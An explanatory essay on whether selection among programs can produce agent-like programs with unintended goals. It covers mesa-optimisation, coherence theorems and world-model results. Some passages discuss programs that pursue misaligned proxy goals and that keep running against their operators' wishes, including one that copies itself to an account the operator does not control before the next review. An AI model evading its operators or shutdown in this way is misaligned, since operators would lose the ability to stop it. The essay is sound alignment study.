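# How selection among programs could produce agents, and what limits them

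## What optimisation pressure, selection and agents are, and how the argument runs

A selection process is anything that varies a set of candidates and keeps some of them. Natural selection does this to organisms, training algorithms to the settings of neural networks, evolutionary searches to short pieces of code, and markets to products, including AI products. None of these processes needs a designer who knows beforehand what the survivors will look like. That is much of their appeal to engineers, who can specify a score and wait for something that scores well.

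Natural selection kept whatever left descendants, and the results include animals that make plans, even plans that don't increase the number of their descendants, such as a vow of celibacy. Since the early 2000s, people concerned with AI safety have asked whether selection among programs could similarly produce programs that pursue ends nobody gave them. Others think this unlikely, or not very worrying, because planning takes computing time and because programs run on machines that somebody owns and can switch off. Deciding between these views requires care with the words "optimiser" and "agent", which each have several meanings in this literature.

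### Optimisation pressure in bits

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process narrows a set of candidates towards those that score or last better. Its usual unit is the bit, one bit for each halving. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, and again in *Measuring Optimization Power* the same year, gave the calculation. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best. Find the share *p* of them that are at least as good as the outcome the process reached. Then

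bits = log₂(1/*p*).

Suppose an engineer generates 1,048,576 random programs for sorting a list, scores every one and keeps the best. Then *p* is 1/1,048,576, which is 1/2²⁰, and the engineer has applied 20 bits. Halving gives the same answer: throw out the worse half and 524,288 programs remain, throw out the worse half of those and 262,144 remain, and after twenty rounds there is one. (A round million comes to 19.9 bits.)

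Doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit, so a single pass of filtering soon becomes impractical. Forty bits would take over a trillion programs. Repeated selection can need far fewer trials. Suppose the sorting program has four parts, each part has 1,024 possible versions, and each part adds to the score independently of the rest. There are again about a trillion combinations, but a process that tries all versions of one part, keeps the best and moves on to the next finds the best combination in only 4,096 trials. This saving depends on each part being worth something by itself. If the program scores zero until all four parts are right, working part by part is no better than guessing. Much of the later argument depends on reachability, which is whether a search that moves in small improving steps can get to a given program.

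The number of bits is relative to a starting pool. An engineer who keeps the best of a million programs written by competent students has also applied 20 bits, but has a much better program. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimising. The number also leaves out the resources used, so exhaustive search scores very well. Yudkowsky suggests dividing by the resources spent when efficiency matters. Sometimes there is no ranking to measure against. One gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, so selection repeats the cycle without optimising anything. Competing programs could do the same.

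The process ranks programs by the criteria it actually applies, which may differ from what its designers wanted. If the engineer's scoring code checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list gets full marks, and 20 bits of pressure may well produce that program. Fitness here means the rate at which a process copies or keeps a variant.

### Selection, control and prediction

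Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, complained that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of thing. A selection process can generate any candidate, get feedback on it, discard it and try another, and only the final output matters. A control process has only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and can steer, but flies only one path, and each correction changes which corrections are still possible. The target it hits is small compared with all the places it might have ended up. We can count the engineer's million programs, but to measure the missile's optimisation in bits, someone must first decide which alternative flights to include and what an unguided missile would have done.

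Selection and control nest inside each other. Effective controllers usually come from a selection process, as animals came from evolution and robot controllers come from training in a physics simulator. The strongest controllers anyone knows how to build also contain a selection process. A chess program plays a single game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by examining many possible moves in its internal model of the board.

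Demski doesn't claim that the line between selection and control is sharp. A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds has the same options at every pull, which looks like selection, but each pull costs real money, and he counts this case as control. Natural selection never stops at a finished product, yet he counts it as selection. By the end of the post he considers whether the words describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Either reading would work here, because we can ask of any program both what process selected it and what it does while it runs.

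Raymond Douglas, in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, draws a different distinction, between two ways something can reliably achieve an outcome. Either predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide its behaviour, or some past process selected behaviour that achieves it. For example, bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection, while a hacker gets into a secure system through prediction. To the defender, both can look like an opponent that keeps finding weaknesses. They behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, where a predictor can work out a new route to the same outcome but selected behaviour tends to fail. Douglas warns that people who mistake selection for prediction see intentions that aren't there and overestimate how well the system will cope with novelty.

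Steering alone doesn't make a system an agent, because a system can steer without predicting anything. A thermostat does this, though other controllers, such as chess engines, predict a great deal.

Douglas lists gradient descent as a selective process. This algorithm trains most neural networks by repeatedly making small changes to their settings to reduce error. A commenter objected that it has no pool of candidates and no competition. Another replied that, like natural selection, it moves by small local steps without foresight, and that one can regard it as choosing among the possible steps. It qualifies under the broad definition of a selection process, but whether conclusions about animals therefore carry over to networks is contested.

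### What makes a system agent-like

An agent-like system chooses its actions by their expected consequences and adjusts when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a version of this idea into an experiment in which researchers change what a system's actions lead to, let the system learn of the change, and see whether it behaves differently.

Their small example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that switches to going left, given enough trials to notice the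 change, passes the test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails it, because the rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

A thermostat reacts to cold by switching on the heater. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the temperature falls. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

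A *bacterium* such as *E. coli* does slightly more. It compares the current concentration of food with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. This requires a short memory but no forecast. If the food contained a slow poison, most cells would still swim towards it, and any adaptation would occur in the population through selection over generations.

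A *self-copying program* is a few lines of code that write themselves into the next free stretch of memory. It ranks lowest of all, no more agent-like than the rock, even if its copies fill a computer. It has nothing like a sensor, and would copy itself even on a machine where copying erased the original and garbled the copy, leaving no working program.

A *chess engine* evaluates the consequences of its moves more thoroughly than any human does, and if a programmer edits the rules in its code, its choice of moves changes at once. Yudkowsky observed of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, that an ordinary player could predict its victory far more easily than its moves. That is a decent sign that the goal of winning helps explain its behaviour. But it evaluates only what happens on the board, so it cannot take account of someone reaching for its power cable.

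*Humans* pass the test in the widest range of situations, partly because they can learn of a change just by being told. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed takes another road. But Kenton and colleagues remark that a person can be almost perfectly agentic in one context and as manipulable as a tool in another.

The trained network is the case that matters most for what follows. Kenton and colleagues hold that it generally fails their test, because its settings are frozen and it won't respond to a change in the effects of its actions. A frozen network could still pass if its inputs told it about the change and its outputs adjusted to suit. The training process passes, because it would have produced a different network in a different world. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A useful way to frame the whole topic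 is to ask when choosing by consequences moves from the selection process into the selected program, so that it continues after selection has stopped.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap that keeps water in is a product of optimisation, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. Demski worries that this definition also excludes plants and probably guided missiles, which pursue complicated results in complicated surroundings without any internal search. He thinks systems can become agent-like without meeting the definition. He seems right, which is one reason to treat agency as a matter of degree.

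Some researchers doubt that any such definition describes a fact. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, and that one has to look at mechanisms. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take four standard conditions (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting) and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes. For example, a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that we can measure how well a formal model fits a system, but cannot measure goal-directedness objectively.

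Observers can still compare cases if they agree on a frame of reference, as people do when they compare speeds. If we draw the boundary around the running program, excluding whoever built it, and count a change in behaviour as adaptation only when it responds to a change in what the program's actions lead to, observers should largely agree on how the five cases compare. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) goes further and gives a formula for the degree of goal-directedness, relative to a stated goal or family of possible goals.

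### Persisting, copying and pursuing a goal

Talk of programs that "survive" tends to confuse three different things: persisting, copying oneself and pursuing a goal. A boulder can persist for a million years without acting to preserve itself, and a process can keep running on an office server because nobody remembers it is there. A program that only copies itself is a replicator, meaning a program or pattern that causes copies of itself to appear, but it has no goal. A chess engine has a goal but doesn't copy or protect itself. The operating system closes it after the game, and none of the moves it considers affect that.

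Selection acts on how well things persist and copy themselves. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Christian Weisgerber (2000) wrote that with replicating agents, mutation and limited resources "you automatically get evolution as well". He uses "agents" loosely, since a few lines of code would qualify. Programs can evolve without having goals, so finding evolution among them is not evidence that they have any. A program may spread through ten thousand machines without trying to, just as a dandelion spreads without trying.

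Goals can also lead a program to persist. Kenton and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents with very different goals share reasons to gather resources and preserve themselves, because an agent that no longer runs achieves nothing. But this requires a system whose model of the world includes its own host environment, meaning the machines, accounts and owners it needs to run. A chess engine's model includes none of these. So a program might be hard to remove because selection kept programs that were hard to remove, or because it worked out that persisting would serve its goals. An operator would want to know which, since a purely selected program will respond to a new obstacle with the same behaviour as before, while one that plans may try something else.

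### The argument in five premises

With these terms, the case for expecting agents to come out of selection among programs has five premises.

1. Some process varies programs and keeps the better ones.
2. Agent-like programs do better, by that process's standard, than programs that are not agent-like.
3. The process can find agent-like programs, and somebody can afford to run them.
4. The goals of these programs need only correlate with what the process selected.
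5. The programs can keep running against their operators' wishes.

If all five premises hold, we should eventually expect programs that pursue their own goals and that their operators fail to stop. Without premise 5, the first four lead to a much milder outcome, in which programs have odd goals but last only as long as their operators tolerate them.

Human evolution inspired the argument, but it supports some premises better than others. Nobody disputes that natural selection varies organisms and keeps some. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that agent-like animals did better because the natural world is so varied that a brain able to work out a response on the spot is more useful than a stock of fixed responses, though exactly when this is true is a separate question. Natural selection evidently could produce brains and bodies able to feed them, though most organisms, such as plants, survive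 without brains. The human case supports premise 4 best. Human desires went along with leaving descendants for a very long time, but people kept those desires after they invented contraceptives.

Human evolution provides no evidence for premise 5. Nearly every program runs on hardware that belongs to someone, whereas nobody was watching early humans with the power to withdraw them. Our evolution therefore can't show that such programs will escape control, because early humans had no operator to escape from.

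Another argument for premise 4 doesn't rely on biology. Hubinger and colleagues point out that however many halvings a process performs, some programs remain that it cannot tell apart. They imagine training a program to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things earn identical scores, and no amount of further pressure in those mazes will separate them. The two would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects. The example doesn't show that the wrong goal is likely, but it does show that a good score in the original mazes is no evidence against it.

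### How the idea developed

The earliest clear version of the comparison seems to be a message Wei Dai sent on 31 December 2003 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He has since reprinted it with comments as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why people do not faithfully serve their genes. He answered that ideas spread and change faster than genes can adapt, increasingly so since the printing press. In his account, genes had given people built-in desires, which birth control lets them satisfy without having children. Genes had also given people a capacity for shared philosophies, and the one most useful to the genes was belief in a God who wants large families. He expected a superintelligence to escape its builders' constraints just as easily.

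Dai argues that ideas from outside divert the brain from reproduction, whereas the later argument is that the brain was never aiming at reproduction. He therefore proposes building only one superintelligence, or keeping several from discussing philosophy with each other. A reader of the reprint also questioned the example, since fertility fell among crowded rodents in John Calhoun's experiments with no ideas to blame. Some argument followed about how far to trust Calhoun.

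Members of the same list were soon arguing about how much selection there would be. In a January 2004 thread, *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, one side held that noticeable pressure takes many generations to build up and that intelligence is a far faster optimiser. The other side replied that Russian breeders had greatly changed wild animals within about a dozen generations.

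Dai says that his message mostly went unnoticed, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, probably reinvented the idea around 2016. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, named the idea in its article *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from the same time, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. A daemon is an optimiser that arises, unintended, from optimisation pressure on another system. In Arbital's account, natural selection optimised DNA so strongly that in one case the DNA came to specify a brain that did its own planning. The brain's goals at first matched reproduction well. Then brains began to share their thoughts, their abilities grew very fast, and in the new circumstances their goals no longer matched reproduction well. The concern was that an artificial general intelligence,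 optimising some part of itself, might lose control to a daemon in that part whose goal was something that had once gone along with, for example, the amount of free memory.

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017. The title of one states its thesis, "Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system".

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues changed both the name and the setting. They thought "daemon" was misleading because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and made people picture something human-like. They called the outer process the base optimiser, and any program it finds that itself searches for good actions a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they gloss as "below", the opposite of "meta". They stressed that a mesa-optimiser is the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it. Their account does not need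 to start from a superintelligence, since the base optimiser can be ordinary gradient descent. They said that the systems of 2019 produced no dangerous mesa-optimisers and that the conditions for getting one were very poorly understood. The new term caught on, and the revision history of the LessWrong Wiki entry shows editors replacing "optimization daemons" with "mesa-optimization".

### Arbital's four conditions

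Arbital's article also proposed a safeguard. Wherever anyone applies optimisation pressure, at least one of four conditions should hold.

The first is that the pressure is too weak to create a daemon, and that people know this reliably. According to the article, all systems of the time were probably weak enough, but not known to be. This is still a problem because the article gives no threshold. Twenty bits of filtering on random programs is surely safe, but nobody has shown how many bits would be unsafe, and the number must depend on how far the starting pool is from a working planner.

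Under the second condition, the thing under pressure is too limited to contain a daemon. In particular, it isn't Turing-complete, meaning that it can't express every computation even with enough time and memory. Arbital's example of a safe case is a three-layer network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. A search over ordinary computer code doesn't meet this condition unless someone deliberately restricts the language or the running time.

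The other two conditions assume that an AI is in charge of the optimising. The first is that the AI understands daemons well enough to avoid creating reasoning mechanisms outside itself. Arbital warns, though, that a rule forbidding one kind of daemon may produce the most similar kind that the rule doesn't mention. The second is that the AI creates only helpers that share all its goals and safety properties, including obedience to the same shutdown button. Neither condition helps much with a market or a training run on a rented cluster, where no such AI is in charge.

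Premise 3 could fail if the pressure is weak or the search space is limited, and premise 4 would be harmless if the helpers shared the original goals. The list barely addresses premise 5, because apart from the shared shutdown button it includes nothing about operators who watch their machines and intervene.

### What the sceptic denies

The opposing claim is that computing costs and monitoring keep such agents rare, weak or easy to stop. A sceptic can accept that selection among programs is everywhere, that agent-like programs would do well if they existed, and that their goals might not be the intended ones. The sceptic disputes premise 3, that selection can find such programs and somebody can afford them, and premise 5, that they can keep running when their operators want them stopped.

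The sceptic objects to premise 3 because planning is hard and uses computing time on every decision. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* observes that an outer selection process works with consequences that have actually happened, while a planner has to model consequences that haven't, across many possible futures. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect a penalty on running time to favour rules of thumb worked out during training, and they note that simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe. They also warn that half a planner may be useless, the same problem that the four-part sorting program has when no part scores alone. But they point out that a short search procedure can replace an enormous table of answers, so a process that favours short programs may favour planners. Which effect is stronger depends on how heavily selection penalises running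 time and program length, and on how varied the program's tasks are.

The sceptic objects to premise 5 on the grounds that programs depend on a host environment. A program needs a processor, storage and usually an account in somebody's name, and the owner of any of these may notice something odd and stop the program. The chance of this depends on the detection lag, which is the time between an unwanted action and its discovery by someone able to stop the program.

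The two denials support each other, because a program that plans heavily uses more computing, and heavy use shows up on a bill. This means they can also fail together if planning comes to need little computing, since agent-like programs would then be both easier to run and harder to spot.

So the sceptic's claim may be true of one computing environment and false of another. Suppose an operator reviews activity once a day, and an unwanted program needs an hour to copy itself to an account the operator doesn't control. Shutting down the original will come too late unless a review happens during that hour. If the program needs a week to get into the other account, a daily review is enough.

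## When selection favours programs that choose their own actions

Whether agent-like programs do better (premise 2) depends largely on the task environment, the range of situations in which the selection process scores a program. A program that only sorts lists gains nothing from planning, but a chess program that never planned would have to start the game already prepared, in some form, for an enormous number of positions.

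Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that consistently good performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimisation. The base optimiser can do this work in advance, by selecting a program with finely tuned fixed responses, or the program can do some of it while running, by searching for a good action in each situation it encounters. They offer a simple model of when it is better to leave some of the work to the program.

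### Dividing the work between training and running

The base optimiser applies *P* bits of optimisation in total. For a training algorithm, *P* should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Suppose the task environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy (a rule that takes a program from what it observes to what it does). The program itself does *x* bits of search each time. Ten bits, for instance, means finding the best of about a thousand possible plans. Finding a program that can do *x* bits of search uses *f*(*x*) of the *P* bits.

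The other *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning the program's fixed responses. They have to cover all *N* kinds of situation, so each kind gets (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N*. The program's own search doesn't need sharing out, because all *x* bits go into the situation at hand. The model assumes that the base optimiser ends up with the *x* that makes the total for each situation as large as possible:

x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x].

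The slope of the expression in brackets is 1 − f′(x)/N, which is zero when

f′(x) = N.

Adding search is therefore worthwhile until one more bit of it would require *N* bits of selection. At that point the base optimiser could do equally well with more tuning, since *N* bits spread over *N* kinds of situation also provide one bit in each.

Hubinger and colleagues leave *f* unspecified. As an example, if *P* = 10,000 and f(x) = 10x², each further bit of search increases *f* by more than the last. Then f′(x) = 20x and x* = N/20.

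| Kinds of situation (N) | Search by the program (x*) | Cost of finding it, f(x*) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 9,000 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten kinds of situation, the program's own search adds a quarter of a bit to a total of a thousand bits. With 200 kinds it adds a tenth to the total, and with 600 it nearly doubles it. Above about 632 kinds, the budget is too small for the amount of search the formula gives, so *x* stays at 31.6 and nothing is left for tuning. Below 632, search adds N/40 bits whatever the value of *P*, so a longer training run makes the gain proportionally smaller but doesn't remove it.

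### Which assumptions carry the result

The argument depends heavily on each kind of situation needing its own policy. When Hubinger and colleagues posted this part of their paper on a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader pointed out that tasks often share a policy. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, did well on many different tasks by predicting text in the same way each time. If 600 kinds of situation need only ten distinct policies, the relevant *N* is 10 and search adds almost nothing. Hubinger and colleagues concede that *N* is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

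The model also assumes that a search program is equally hard to find in every environment, on the grounds that search is a general procedure that looks the same everywhere. Another reader called this "blatantly false" because efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. Finding the longest path through a network, for example, is hard in general but easy if every link runs one way and there are no loops. The reply was that the difficulty does vary, but that environments differ more in how much optimisation they need, though neither side offered measurements.

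The smooth cost function also leaves out the possibility that search needs some basic machinery before it works at all. Suppose the base optimiser must first use 1,000 bits for this machinery, such as a place to store candidate plans and a way to compare them. With 200 kinds of situation, the total with search is then 50 bits, the same as without it. With 600 kinds it is 30, far above the 16.7 without search. But a process that moves in small improving steps would lose score throughout the first 1,000 bits, because those bits are taken from tuning and produce nothing yet. It might therefore stay with fixed responses even though a searching program would do almost twice as well. In that case premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false.

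The model also leaves out running time, though 30 bits of brute-force search means comparing about a billion plans at every decision. And it treats a bit of search as equal to a bit of tuning, which is right only if the search is accurate. A reader of the forum version noted that an accurate search needs correct information about which options the program has, what each would lead to, and how good those results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches so well partly because its builders gave it the exact rules. The same reader noted that the systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use built-in search as AlphaZero does, and that most of their optimisation seemed to happen in training.

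That reader went further and doubted that realistic tasks ever require search, since a large enough bundle of learned rules of thumb might reach any level of performance. Someone replied with a game designed to defeat rules of thumb. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to a string of text, and a standard scrambling function (SHA-256) replaces the string with a number that looks random. After ten turns, the player wins if the first binary digit is 1. The one-player version has only 1,024 sequences of moves, so a program that tries them all will almost certainly find a winning one, but the scrambled output has almost no pattern for a rule of thumb to use. The doubter accepted the example but replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, and admitted having no definition of the term. The question seems unresolved. Search clearly helps in some tasks, but it is hard to say beforehand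 which practical tasks are among them.

### Mazes and the pressure towards short programs

Even a single, unvarying task can favour search if the base optimiser is biased towards short programs. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly all base optimisers to have some such bias. Engineers may explicitly penalise complexity, neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty, and a network of limited size can store only a limited amount of detail.

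Their example is a program that must output the route through one particular maze. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways onward at each. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. A general path-finding routine that reads the maze's layout when it runs might take 250 characters of code, or 2,000 bits. A process that favours short programs would select the routine, which would also solve other mazes, although training included only one. If the maze had 500 junctions, the list would take only 500 bits, and the process would select it instead.

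The argument depends on the task having structure to exploit. If a program must learn random labels for a set of pictures, no procedure is shorter than the list of labels. When there is structure, pressure towards short programs favours general procedures, but these need not be planners. For example, keeping one hand on the wall gets a walker through any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. This rule is even shorter than a path-finding routine, and it works without comparing routes or predicting where a turn leads.

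If variety favours search, developers could discourage search by restricting each program's tasks. Hubinger and colleagues mention the proposal to build many narrow AI services instead of one general system. This works in the model, but the services achieve less than a general program with the same number of bits. If 60 services each handle ten of the 600 kinds of situation and share the same 10,000 bits equally, each does half a bit of search, and the total per situation is 16.9 bits, compared with 31.7 for the single general program. To match the general program, the 60 services would need almost 19,000 bits in total. A developer who can't supply the extra bits, or whose competitors won't, has a reason to build the general program. Developers could also build the search in by hand, as AlphaZero's did, which makes the base optimiser less likely to produce another search inside the network.

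Tasks that involve people may be harder to make safe in this way. People plan, so a program that predicts them well may need some way to reason about planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that the program could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. A sceptical reader objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't thereby photosynthesise. The step from reasoning to doing is more plausible for planning, because planning is itself a computation. But a program might well predict a shopper's choices from past purchases without imitating how the shopper decides.

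### Selection theorems and coherence

A model with an invented cost function can show how selection might favour agents, but it can't establish that selection does. In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for selection theorems. According to LessWrong's *Selection Theorems*, he defined these as results that identify something about the form of the agents that selection will favour across a broad class of environments, such as what sort of thing their goals are or what they represent about their surroundings. A full theorem would have roughly this form: in any environment of type E, under any process that keeps programs scoring above S, the survivors have structure A.

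A selection theorem may prove only a property of the best strategies, without mentioning selection. Anyone who applies it then has to assume that selection tends to find those strategies, or something near them. The start-up cost in the toy model shows how this assumption can fail.

Coherence theorems are the best-known examples. A trading program might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, it would hold what it started with and have three cents less. A market would tend to eliminate this program, or its owner would fix it. Many writers on AI have generalised from such cases. They hold that theorems prove any agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative does better in at least one case and never does worse.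 Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how much the agent values the possible outcomes.

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves a program must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Gaps in a program's preferences give reason to doubt that claim. Suppose a program has no preference between a coffee voucher and a tea voucher, and still has none when ten cents is added to the coffee voucher. It can't value the two vouchers equally, because then the extra ten cents would make it prefer the coffee voucher. So it lacks the complete ranking of options that maximising expected utility requires. It could lose ten cents by swapping the coffee voucher with ten cents for the tea voucher, and then the tea voucher for a plain coffee voucher. But it can avoid that loss without completing its ranking, by never accepting anything worse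 than an option it has already given up.

Wentworth's own treatment of agents with internal memory supports the same conclusion. In his subagents argument, an agent that avoids dominated strategies ends up with several utility functions at once, like a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects.

Even if a program did fit the formula, that may not mean much. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap perfectly maximises an objective that scores 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Rohin Shah, in a post that LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* lists, denied that coherence arguments entail goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Adam Bales is more thoroughly sceptical in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which Riley Harris summarises. He rejects the claims that AI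 will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of something that did maximise it.

Grace's "force" is plausible wherever programs lose resources through inconsistent choices, as the trading program does. Its strength would depend on how often others offer such trades and how much the program loses on each one. Selection would not remove a spam filter for having circular preferences about holidays, because those preferences would not make it lose resources.

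### From competence to a model of the world

Researchers have made more progress with theorems about world models, because these start from performance instead of consistent preferences. In this work, a world model is anything that gives the probability of each next state of the environment, given the present state and an action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, since a system can keep observing the world itself.

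Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that sufficiently general competence makes one unavoidable. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. Somebody gives the agent a goal consisting of up to *n* sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability *p* with an error of at most

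√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The mouse on the icy floor shows how the proof works. Each step goes the way the mouse intended with probability 0.75. Before taking 100 such steps, the mouse must commit to a bet on whether at most *k* of them or more than *k* will go the intended way, and it gets cheese if it is right. A mouse that chooses well will bet on "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 74, and on "at most *k*" from 75 upwards. An observer who sees only these bets can infer a probability of about 0.75, even if the mouse never represented that number.

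Longer goals allow a more accurate estimate of the probability. With *p* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.09 for goals of 51 sub-goals and at most 0.03 for goals of 501. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 501 sub-goals, the error is still at most 0.09. But Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for an agent whose goals concern only the immediate effect of its next action. Even a perfect agent of that kind can have a policy that gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

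They tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the extracted model still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging for the method, though 20 states is very few.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens several of these assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, it may see only part of the state, and it has to do well only on average over a range of tests. In the case of partial sight, each test prescribes a sequence of actions and asks the agent to bet on whether some result will follow. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If one answer is right with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent gives the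 worse answer with probability *w*, then

regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For a result that is 90% likely, *m* is 0.4 and regret is 0.89*w*. Average regret of 0.05 on such tests means the agent bets the wrong way less than 6% of the time. For a result that is 51% likely, regret would stay below 0.04 even if the agent always bet the wrong way. Nayebi therefore has to assume that a fair fraction of the tests have probabilities far from 50%, and that the likely answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. Otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer might pass.

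The same reasoning can be used to work out when a program needs memory. Suppose a program turns left or right into one of two corridors that look identical. The door at the end is open 90% of the time in the left corridor and 10% of the time in the right one. A program that doesn't remember which way it turned will give the same answers in both, so on average it can be right only half the time. Its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. Selection that keeps only programs with lower regret than this will eliminate every program that can't tell the two corridors apart.

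An agent will bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance, and Nayebi proves that one can't in general recover the probabilities from such simple bets, even if the agent is perfect. To recover them, one must offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds. Nayebi also compares the internal variables a program needs when conditions shift to emotions, but the mathematics supports only the weaker claim that the program must keep track of which conditions it is in.

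Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result of Richens and colleagues in another way, for goals whose achievement the agent can fully observe. Together, these papers make a good case that selection for broad, long-range competence will produce programs that contain a lot of predictive information. It follows, as Richens and colleagues also conclude, that no process can select a program that is reliably good at long tasks where the world is too complicated or changeable to model.

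### Whether a world model implies a goal

None of these theorems shows that the program has a goal of its own. In the experiments and proofs of Richens and colleagues, someone else supplies the goal, and the same policy has to serve any goal, including opposite ones. They say that any two of environment, goal and policy can determine the third, but the environment alone doesn't determine the goal. A navigation app contains a detailed model of the roads, but it doesn't recommend a route until someone enters a destination.

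In Nayebi's tests where the agent sees only part of its environment, the actions are prescribed and the agent just predicts what will happen. A program that can only make predictions could therefore pass all of these tests.

The theorems also don't show that the program plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A result for agents with a single goal shows how a policy can carry information about the environment without planning. Harwood, Faustino and Altair, in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), prove that the best policy for any one goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes carries *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits,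 exactly as much as a table listing the right action for each state holds. Somebody who knew the goal could learn about the world from this table. But a program that only looks up actions in it doesn't predict their consequences, and would fail as soon as the goal changed.

A world model makes a planner easier to obtain. As Harwood and colleagues observe, a program with a perfect model and enough computing power could act optimally by using the model to predict the outcome of each possible action and picking the best. In the toy model, a program that already predicts well should have a lower *f*(*x*), because accurate search requires prediction. If this halved *f*(*x*), then with 200 kinds of situation the program would do 20 bits of search where it previously did 10, and the total would rise from 55 bits to 60. So selection for prediction might bring a process close to an agent without producing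 one. Whether the process produces an agent depends on whether it rewards good choices of action or only good forecasts.

### Whether "agent" is the right category

Some critics of selection theorems think we should study selection processes and whatever they construct, without assuming that the products are agents. Forecasters, lookup tables and bundles of rules of thumb can all score well, but a theorem only about which kinds of agent will survive excludes them from the start. Wentworth himself has written about the "agent-like structure problem", the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside.

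A program that searches may not do so all the time. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* described watching a child play logic puzzles. When a puzzle was new, the child tried moves and took them back, much as a chess program does. With practice she recognised solutions at once, but when the puzzles got harder she went back to trying moves. If search is the standard, she was more agent-like on some days than on others, and a trained program could easily be like this too.

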